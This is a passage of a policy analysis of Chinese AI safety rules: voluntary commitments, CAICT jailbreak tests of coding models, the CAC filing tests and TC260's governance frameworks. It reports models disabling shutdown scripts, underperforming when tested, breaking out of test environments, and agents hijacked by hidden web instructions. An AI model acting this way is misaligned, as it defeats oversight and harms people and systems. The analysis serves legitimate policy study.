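CAICT's own tests are more informative. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models from three signatories: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the results, which CAICT published in full that November. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts got functional attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of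 requests when testers used advanced tricks to get round refusals. They resisted 53.7 percent of the time when asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

These tests went beyond what the signatories had promised to test for and came from an institution with close links to the government. They show that a Chinese body can measure at least one catastrophic risk and is willing to publish unfavourable results about Chinese models. But the models were already open-source, so the results came too late to inform the decision to release them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, reports that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. Anonymity protects companies from embarrassment and removes much of the pressure to improve.

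CAICT's report of the results also helps explain why the commitments contain so little about catastrophe. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, although Yu had warned about it in Shanghai four months earlier. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

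Testing continued in 2026. CAICT, which works with the AIIA to recruit companies, invited them to register for a new batch of evaluations in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme covers the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which companies develop models. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

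There appears to have been no 2026 round of disclosures under the December 2024 commitments, and no new signatories. Newer initiatives have mostly dealt with other subjects. In July 2026, 31 companies including Tencent and Baidu signed a pledge on how AI agents handle personal information, according to 新浪网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). That month the authorities also began building a safety benchmark for large models, partly because of concerns about data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

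### The dispute over a second round

Some observers think DeepSeek backed away from the commitments in July 2025. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that DeepSeek and other key companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader commented under the article that this was highly misleading. According to the reader, the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so companies had not signed it, and DeepSeek and others had recently disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

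The document is the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, which Yu and representatives of other institutions presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The full text, which CAICT (2025) published with its account of the event, doesn't quite fit either description.

The revised version contains seven promises that the parties will treat as their code of conduct, rather than a work plan. The first five are essentially unchanged from December 2024. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios, without saying what these are. It no longer mentions agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements". The revision therefore comes a little closer to addressing catastrophic misuse but drops the only reference to loss of control. The seventh is a new promise to cooperate internationally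 on safety and to spread the benefits of AI.

The text does not list signatories, so DeepSeek's absence from it does not show whether the company was a signatory. The commitments are made in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to bodies such as UK AISI. Its founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, and included none of the 17 original signatories. The text mentions companies only where CAICT describes its next steps, which are to work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing. Concordia AI described the five new companies as joining the original 17, which suggests that DeepSeek was still a signatory.

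The missing signatures are therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek or anyone else had withdrawn, but they leave it unclear whether the original 17 ever accepted the new promise on misuse. The 43 published practices don't settle this, since they concern six commitments rather than seven. An evaluator who wants to hold DeepSeek to its own commitments should use the December 2024 version.

### How much the promises have converged

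Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argued in January 2025 that Chinese and Western companies were converging. The two sets of commitments use similar and sometimes identical language, and he thought it likely that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He hoped this convergence could help companies reach an informal international consensus while their governments struggled to agree.

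The promises match in substance in several places. Both sets of companies say they will manage risks throughout a model's life, red-team their models, tell the public about capabilities and limits, and do safety research. The Chinese companies might not have made these promises, and because they did, outsiders can question them in terms they have already accepted.

The other commitments resemble the Seoul ones only in wording. Singer writes that both groups promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the AIIA commitment on testing does not mention severe threats, and its list of priorities points companies towards ordinary commercial uses. Crossing a "risk baseline" need not have any consequence without a promise to stop, even though the term sounds like a threshold. Singer acknowledges the difference over red lines, and Concordia AI notes that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis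 on critical thresholds. The Chinese companies accepted roughly the same good practices as the Seoul signatories, but not the part that could prevent a release.

Similar promises also do not guarantee similar conduct. By October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues judged compliance with the Seoul commitments to be patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories, including Zhipu, had fulfilled them. Since then, the leading American companies have softened their pledges to pause, which partly explains any narrowing of the gap between Chinese and Western commitments on whether a company must stop.

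### Whether outsiders could detect a breach

The Seoul commitments included one promise that was easy to check, to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The AIIA commitments have no such deadline, and the public cannot see most of what the companies promised to do.

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese releases, according to China Economic Review, but this does not establish that any particular company broke the transparency commitment. Many of those releases came before December 2024, and two of the nine companies counted never signed. The signatories also promised to inform the public of potential risks, not to publish test results. They may disclose those risks in a service agreement, so a company could argue that a general warning in its terms of use covers every model it releases. It is still fair to criticize the commitments because, as the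 count shows, the transparency promise has produced little public evidence.

The promise to test before release is even harder to check. For example, UK AISI easily got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals, but this does not show that DeepSeek skipped its red-teaming. DeepSeek might have found the same weakness and released the model anyway, which the commitments would have allowed.

Outsiders would probably learn of poor data protection or infrastructure security only after a leak or a break-in, but they can see whether a company publishes research. Researchers at Alibaba, for example, posted a paper in January 2025 on using debates between two strong models to help a weaker model supervise them. The sixth commitment doesn't specify how much research a company must do, so a single paper might satisfy it.

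American companies' promises have had a similar problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, concluded that companies that make public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify. The AIIA signatories could simply publish a short record with each model of who tested it, for which dangers, when and with what result. CAICT already collects information from the companies and tests some of their models, so it would be well placed to check these records.

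Even as they stand, the commitments are useful as a minimum. HSE can recognise a trade federation's code as good practice, and an alliance guided by a ministry is a rough Chinese equivalent of such a federation. Six of the seven main developers have signed, so it would be hard for Moonshot, which never did, to argue that testing before release is unusual to expect. But a developer could meet this minimum in full and still publish a model it knew to be dangerous.

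The AIIA has no stated power to punish a signatory, but its promises can become law. Singer recounts that working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that the recommendations later formed the basis of China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

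## China's binding rules for generative AI services

Companies face no stated penalty for ignoring the AIIA commitments, but they cannot lawfully run a public chatbot in China without dealing with a regulator. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI services, issued them with six other central government bodies.

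### Who has to comply

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They also cover companies that offer a model through an API. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

The rules exempt companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI, as long as they do not offer it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) points out that this exemption, which the government added after public comments on a draft, greatly reduced the burden of compliance.

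The exemption makes sense for a regulator of online content, because output that nobody in China sees is unlikely to affect Chinese public opinion. It makes less sense for catastrophic risk. A Chinese company doesn't have to file a model that it offers only to customers abroad, but a customer in Brazil could use that model to attack a hospital as easily as a customer in Shanghai could.

Covered companies are legally responsible for what their models produce. They must uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and use lawful training data. If they discover someone using the service for illegal activities, they must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report the matter. This duty would cover a user who tries to write malware, but it applies only once the service is running. Developers also cannot carry it out when other people run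 the model's weights.

Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. They do enforce rules on AI products. In the first phase of one campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 offending products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

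### From application to approval

To file, a provider submits a security assessment and registers its service. The Measures require filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that in practice it generally covers all public-facing products, and possibly some meant only for businesses. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous ChinaTalk newsletter contributor who wrote it, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers described procedures that kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

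A company usually starts with the algorithm registry, which the government created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. This step is largely a formality. A public-facing generative service then goes through a second, much harder filing. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also sets up accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC to try the model before launch. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations.

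Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say many firms only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's account of repeated testing fits Sheehan's view better. A company cannot launch until it satisfies the CAC, although one lawyer said it cannot really fail because it can always change the model and try again.

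By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. Another 955 apps and features had gone through a simpler local registration, which is open to products that call a model someone else has already filed. At the end of 2025, the number of filed services was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

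Officials in Beijing said in February that they had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects models or requires companies to change them.

### Whether publishing weights requires a filing

The Measures do not mention open weights. On the most natural reading, a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no public service in mainland China does not have to file. The filing duty applies to those who provide a service that generates content, and weights do not generate content until someone runs them.

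In February 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court similarly held that a platform offering modified open-source image models was a generative AI service provider under the Measures, although the case concerned copyright. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the court gave weight to three facts: the platform served end users directly, had adapted the model for particular uses and earned money from the results. By this reasoning, a company that turns open weights into a product has the duties of a provider, while one that only supplies the underlying technology is in a more neutral position.

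The CAC could take a broader view. The Measures define providers to include those who offer services through APIs "and other means", and the mainland public can download the weights. Rules issued in late 2022 on synthetic media also require filings from companies that supply technology to service providers. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and once for its business products. But neither text clearly covers a developer that uploads model weights and has no further dealings with the people who download them.

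Most of the main Chinese developers also run a chatbot or an API in China, and they have to file those services. However, the Measures do not require them to wait for approval of the service before publishing the model's weights. Once the weights are published, the CAC can no longer prevent anyone from obtaining the model.

Developers have a commercial reason to file. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required companies building on someone else's foundation model to use one filed with the regulator. (TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which the CAC guides.) The 2025 national standard does not repeat this requirement, but the simpler registration is still available only for products that call a filed model. An unfiled open model is therefore less convenient for Chinese businesses, but not for users abroad.

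### What the security assessment checks

The 2024 document, TC260-003, explained how to carry out the security assessment that companies submit with a filing. TC260 then turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation issued as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Zhipu had helped with the 2024 document. The "T" in the national standard's number marks it as recommended, but companies have good reason to follow it because it supports the filing process.

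Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. They also set a minimum number of test questions for each risk, which gives a rough idea of the priorities.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
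| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 140 |
| Poor reliability in sensitive services | 2 | wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The first two groups contain 17 of the 31 risks and account for three quarters of the required questions. Only about three items are narrowly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism. Terrorism, ethnic hatred and discrimination are also concerns in many other countries. Two items cover privacy and personal information, both in the group on other people's rights.

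The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company samples it, and it may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company samples the data again after collection and filters all of it before training. An assessor then examines at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96 percent must be clean, and uses software to check at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 percent must be clean. The company also needs people's consent to train on their personal information, unless another law permits it to do so without consent.

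These checks could matter a lot for open-weight models, because users have a harder time extracting knowledge a model never learned than knowledge it was trained to withhold. But the filters search for the listed risks. A laboratory protocol for making a pathogen more contagious is neither subversive nor discriminatory, so it could pass unless the company treated it as a danger to health or as terrorist content.

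The company then builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

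At least 90 percent of the answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions from the refusal bank, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of 300 questions that it should answer.

### An example of a pass and a fail

Suppose a company tests three successive versions of a model and gets the following results.

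| Test | Required | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, checked by people | at least 900 | 938 | 951 | 944 |
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, checked by software | at least 900 | 929 | 947 | 936 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should refuse | at least 285 | 276 | 294 | 288 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should answer | at most 15 | 6 | 24 | 11 |
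| Result | | fail | fail | pass |

Version 1 fails because it refuses only 92 percent of the questions it should refuse. The company then trains the model to refuse more often, but version 2 refuses 8 percent of the harmless questions. Version 3 is within both limits and passes, even though people found 56 unacceptable answers.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 questions had asked how to make a nerve agent, and version 3 had given accurate instructions each time instead of an acceptable answer. Its score would fall from 944 to 934, and it would still pass. The standard has no separate pass mark for any one risk, so an answer that could help kill thousands of people counts the same as one that defames a celebrity. An average can work for ordinary content because each bad answer does limited harm, but it is unsuitable for risks where a single answer can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

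The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's original output, before any filter has changed it. This suits open-weight models, because a company cannot meet the requirement with a filter that people who download the weights would not have. However, the standard does not require a test of what the model can do once users have removed its refusals.

### What the risk list leaves out

None of the 31 risks is about weapons, cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, or loss of control. The closest are promotion of terrorism, harm to national security, danger to another person's health, and a general item for other content that the law prohibits. A cautious company could write questions about explosives or nerve agents under these headings, but a company could also fill the same quota with questions about extremist slogans and diet advice.

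The 2024 document had come closer. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this was in the general provisions and the assessment covered only the later chapters, so the warning led to no test. The national standard dropped the warning. It requires companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models and guard against attacks on their inputs, but these measures protect the service from attackers and do little to prevent the service from harming other people.

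The other binding rules do not fill the gap. The Interim Measures require providers to label generated images and video, and separate rules in force since September 2025 require both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. Labels help people recognise a fake video, but they do not stop malware from working. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, on security oversight and on using AI to improve cybersecurity. These provisions express state policy and do not require developers to run any particular test.

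### What the tests are likely to catch

The CAC does not publish what its officials test, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content was the top priority. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise say the Measures focus particularly on the safety of online content. The process probably keeps many politically sensitive answers out of Chinese chatbots, because a provider has to meet numerical limits and officials can keep sending the model back.

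Passing the official assessment is weak evidence that a model will resist a determined user. The standard requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek illegal content, but users can disguise harmful requests. The coding models that CAICT tested in 2025 rejected fewer than 40 percent of disguised requests, far below the standard's 95 percent target for plain questions. Just Security also cites a Cisco study in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts. Neither study repeated the official assessment, so they do not show that these models would have failed it.

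Companies can also train their models on the test questions. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the final assessment to use different questions. A model's 95 percent refusal rate may therefore be higher than its refusal rate on new questions.

Neo Research reported in June 2026 that Chinese models often recognise when they are being tested. A model that notices a test might refuse a request it would grant to an ordinary user. This makes a good result harder to trust, although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently. The risk seems especially high for filing tests, since the standard describes in detail what the questions must cover and the questions are easy to write to a recognisable pattern.

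### Whether a lab can comply without testing for dangerous capabilities

SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted safety disclosures for Chinese releases, has claimed that a Chinese lab can obey every rule without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. The texts of the rules support this. The Measures require a security assessment, but under the standards that assessment covers the 31 risks. The 2024 warning about weapons and self-replication did not include a test, and neither the labelling rules nor the amended Cybersecurity Law adds one.

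TC260 has also published an emergency response guide for generative AI, which covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and recommends that providers monitor inputs and outputs in real time. But it is only guidance, and it deals with incidents rather than a model's capabilities before release.

Even a company that added weapons questions to its filing would not necessarily have evaluated its model's dangerous capabilities. A content test measures whether the model gives a forbidden answer, not what it could do if it didn't refuse. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens and good refusal training could get a perfect score on the Chinese test.

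The CAC may apply requirements beyond the written rules. Providers must explain their data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and officials could privately ask for a test of hacking ability before accepting a filing. Bit Wise's interviews contain no sign that officials did so in 2024, and there is no public evidence either way for the most capable models of 2026.

Some companies test their models without being legally required to. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but had not disclosed the results. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. SemiAnalysis's point is therefore about what the law guarantees, because a developer's filing does not show that it tested carefully, even if it did.

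### Adding catastrophic risks to the filing

Supporters of the Chinese system can reply that it already has the part that is hardest to create, a government check that a service must pass before launch. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose adding catastrophic risks to both halves of this assessment. The documents that a company keeps for its filing would include a frontier safety framework that names several capability thresholds beyond the model's current level and the extra safeguards for each. The tests would include evaluations for catastrophic risk, such as those that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. Regulators could let developers choose their own thresholds or require particular safeguards at fixed ones.

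Zhang and colleagues base their proposal on the four phases of China's emergency-response system: prevention and preparation, early warning, response, and recovery. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety frameworks would cover the first two phases. Setting thresholds and planning safeguards in advance would count as preparation, and regular capability tests would give early warning, much as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes.

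The idea has some precedent in Chinese rules. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2024 warning about malware, weapons and self-replication as a basis for a new standard. TC260 had released that document as finished guidance, not as the preliminary draft they describe, which makes the precedent slightly stronger and the warning's later disappearance more significant. The 2025 standard also shows that Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical pass marks, which most Western frameworks avoid.

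The added workload is not a serious obstacle. The CAC accepted 133 new filings in September and October 2026, and most of those services did not need a biological weapons test. If the seven main developers each released four flagship models a year, regulators would have to review 28 sets of evaluations annually. Finding officials or contractors who can judge the evaluations would be harder, since a person trained to spot subversive text may not know whether a model has solved the difficult step in making a toxin.

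The scoring would also have to change. If a regulator added 50 weapons questions to the bank of 2,000, about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model could fail all of them and still pass overall. Catastrophic risks need their own thresholds, and testers need versions of the model that do not refuse requests. A test might also understate a model's abilities if the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms.

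Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that capability tests work best for foreseen dangers and depend on well-chosen thresholds and on companies keeping their promises. They add that companies that assess themselves may hide problems, and that government requirements can become rigid. The filing system already relies heavily on self-assessment, and regulators must keep companies' commercial secrets. Without a new duty to publish results, outsiders would still see only the name of an approved service on a list.

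The largest gap concerns open weights. Zhang and colleagues would add their tests to the approval process for services, so a developer could still publish a dangerous model's weights before applying for approval, or without ever applying. To prevent this, the testing requirement would have to apply to publishing the weights.

Chinese scholars have proposed ways to do that. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Ordinary open-source technology would go through filing, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to forbid publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make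 components of biological or chemical weapons.

None of this was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026. The Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The officials also raised the leakage and theft of AI technology, which suggests that public safety was not their only concern. In July, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called for faster work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Such a law could extend the pre-launch check to open weights.

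## The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials describe catastrophic AI risks much more fully in guidance than in binding rules. The main guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's direction. Companies would find it hard to reject this benchmark as foreign, since Alibaba and Huawei are among the contributors thanked in the 2025 version. The framework also covers risks that the filing tests leave out.

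### How the warnings changed from 2024 to 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed loss of control last among the ethical risks. TC260 treated it as a future risk that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". It was more concrete about weapons, warning that AI could help people without expertise to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help build cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. TC260 said developers should keep sensitive data about weapons of mass destruction out of their training sets.

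Version 2.0 made loss of control more prominent. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework warned that AI might seek resources and power after a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix that begins with human control and says that people should "retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 suggested circuit breakers that could shut a system down in extreme situations.

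Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but in response it recommended only assessing more carefully how flaws spread from these models to products built on them. It added that terrorists might obtain knowledge about weapons through AI systems that search outside sources, and it repeated the 2024 advice about training data in nearly the same words.

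TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) cites reports of actual incidents in which some models disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, and others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In some cases, models trying to improve their test scores broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems. TC260 does not name the companies, but this last description resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

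### The three classes of risk in version 3.0

TC260 divides AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, and include false answers, poisoned training data and models that deceive their testers. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI, and include accidents with robots, agents that exceed their authority, and cyberattacks. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, and also include AI escaping human control.

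One incident can involve all three types of risk. If an agent hides its abilities from testers, breaks into another company's servers and then resists attempts to stop it, the deception is an inherent risk, the attack is an application risk, and the escape from control is a derivative risk. The framework groups its technical countermeasures by the same three types, so a developer worried about such an agent would have to combine advice from all three groups.

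TC260 says that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. A Chinese developer therefore can't cite its own government's guidance to support a claim that refusal training makes published weights safe. TC260 also criticises closed models because their rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit.

On cyberattacks, TC260 warns that attackers can now use ordinary language to have AI carry out complex operations, and that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail. It adds that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could decide on its own to attack a system that blocks it. In the worst case, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning.

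TC260 also wrote the standard for the filing tests, which omits these dangers even though the committee clearly knew about them.

### Grading a model that can hack

Under the principles in Appendix 1 of version 3.0, an AI system's risk grade depends on what it is used for, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it, and its safety measures should match the grade. Version 2.0 introduced the same three factors and five risk levels (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious), as described in SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

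Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can break into a poorly defended company network without help. The table applies the three factors to three possible users, with illustrative grades on the 2025 scale.

| User and purpose | Intelligence | Scale | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher checks pupils' code | high | one school | low or moderate |
| An electricity company looks for flaws in its own control systems | high | one company | considerable or major |
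| A criminal group attacks hospitals | high | thousands of targets | extremely serious |

The model is the same in every row. This way of grading suits a hospital or banking regulator, who knows what a system is for and can require stricter measures for riskier uses. It is much less helpful to a developer publishing open weights, because the teacher and the criminals can download the same file. The developer might call the risk moderate if it grades the model by typical use, but the risk is extremely serious if it grades by the worst realistic use. The worst realistic use is the better basis for open weights because the release is permanent.

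The intelligence factor is the closest of the three to a capability threshold, but it is too general. A model can be mediocre at most office work but excellent at finding vulnerabilities. A dangerous-capability evaluation would measure hacking ability directly, for example by counting how often the model completes an attack from start to finish.

Even after assigning the highest grade, the developer would have to find safeguards that work when someone else has the weights. The circuit breakers that TC260 suggested cannot shut down a copy of the model on a criminal's computer.

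### Guidance for developers and for AI agents

Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them and using them. SESEC traces this arrangement to version 2.0, which replaced advice for different groups with advice for each stage of a system's life. Under version 3.0, companies are to build safety into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report.

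Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state media that testing should change as the technology does. He described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators applied this system to dangerous capabilities, it would be stricter than the AIIA commitments, because companies would no longer be the only ones assessing their models.

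But this system is unfinished. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told 央广网 that China still urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His criticism is credible because his centre, like Li's academy, helped write version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua.

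Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for AI agents. The main text lists four kinds of risk from agents. An agent may have its credentials stolen or hold too much authority, misunderstand its task or have its goal hijacked, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or rely on a corrupted memory. For example, an office assistant that can read web pages and make payments might find a hidden instruction on a page, adopt it as its new task and send money to a thief.

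Xinhuanet (新华网) and CAICT published a more practical guide for assistant-type agents in June 2026. It recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, isolating what they run, and having a person approve dangerous operations. Under the guide, a hospital's assistant may not replace a doctor's judgement, and a person must approve any action that moves money. The guide sorts products into five levels, from basic compliance at L1 to resistance against sophisticated, persistent attackers at L5. The levels rate a product's protections, unlike TC260's grades, which rate risk. The guide also stresses using authoritative knowledge sources, and Xinhuanet recommends Xinhua's own news archive as one, so it has an interest in this advice.

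Such controls help a company that wants its agent to behave, and they make it harder for an agent to start an attack on its own. But someone who downloads a model to attack others will leave them out.

### What the framework cannot settle

The framework differs from a frontier safety framework because it does not set capability thresholds. Version 1.0 came closest when it called for registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but it gave no number. The grading principles in version 3.0 rely on three broad factors, two of which concern how people use a system rather than what it can do.

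The principles do not create a clear duty to halt either. They call for timely measures against risks to national security or human survival, which could include cancelling a release but need not. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 are meant to stop a system in an emergency and do not govern whether a developer should publish a model.

Version 1.0 asked that AI systems' capabilities and safety risks be "properly" disclosed. A company could follow this advice with a paragraph in its documentation, without publishing a safety framework or any test results.

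A developer that ignores the framework's advice faces no penalty under it. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer likewise compared version 2.0 to the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

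Although no law requires developers to follow the framework, Wen's point still gives them a reason to pay attention to it, because an official could ask a developer why it had ignored the warning about open models. HSE's method would also give the framework some weight, since the CAC's role in drafting it suggests that the regulator approves of it. But the CAC has not turned the passages on catastrophic risk into tests that a company must pass.

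Version 3.0 may be stricter with people who use open models. In a longer version of Wen's interview, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said Version 3.0 listed prohibited acts for downloading and using them. Such prohibitions may restrain law-abiding businesses but are unlikely to deter criminals who are already willing to break laws against hacking. They also don't restrict the developer's decision to publish a model.

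TC260's stated priorities make a strict reading even harder. In version 1.0 it said to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and in version 3.0 it calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority". The same sentence in version 3.0 makes preventing AI risks the starting point and goal of governance, so innovation does not automatically take precedence. But a developer facing a close decision could cite the priority on innovation in favour of release, whereas British safety law favours safety in close decisions through its test of gross disproportion.

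That sentence in version 3.0 also calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. TC260 therefore probably does not think the framework already supplies such norms.

### Steps that could create requirements

The CAC has gone furthest on agents. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines that, according to The Straits Times, require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. They are more specific than the framework's principle of human control. But a duty to improve is hard to enforce without a required level of performance, and a developer could improve a great deal and still have a dangerous agent.

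The grading principles may also become a formal standard. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard for classifying and grading AI risks. According to SESEC, the standard's title refers to a method for grading AI applications, which suggests that it could have the same difficulty with open weights as the principles. The standard would be more useful if it included a method for grading models whose future uses developers cannot know.

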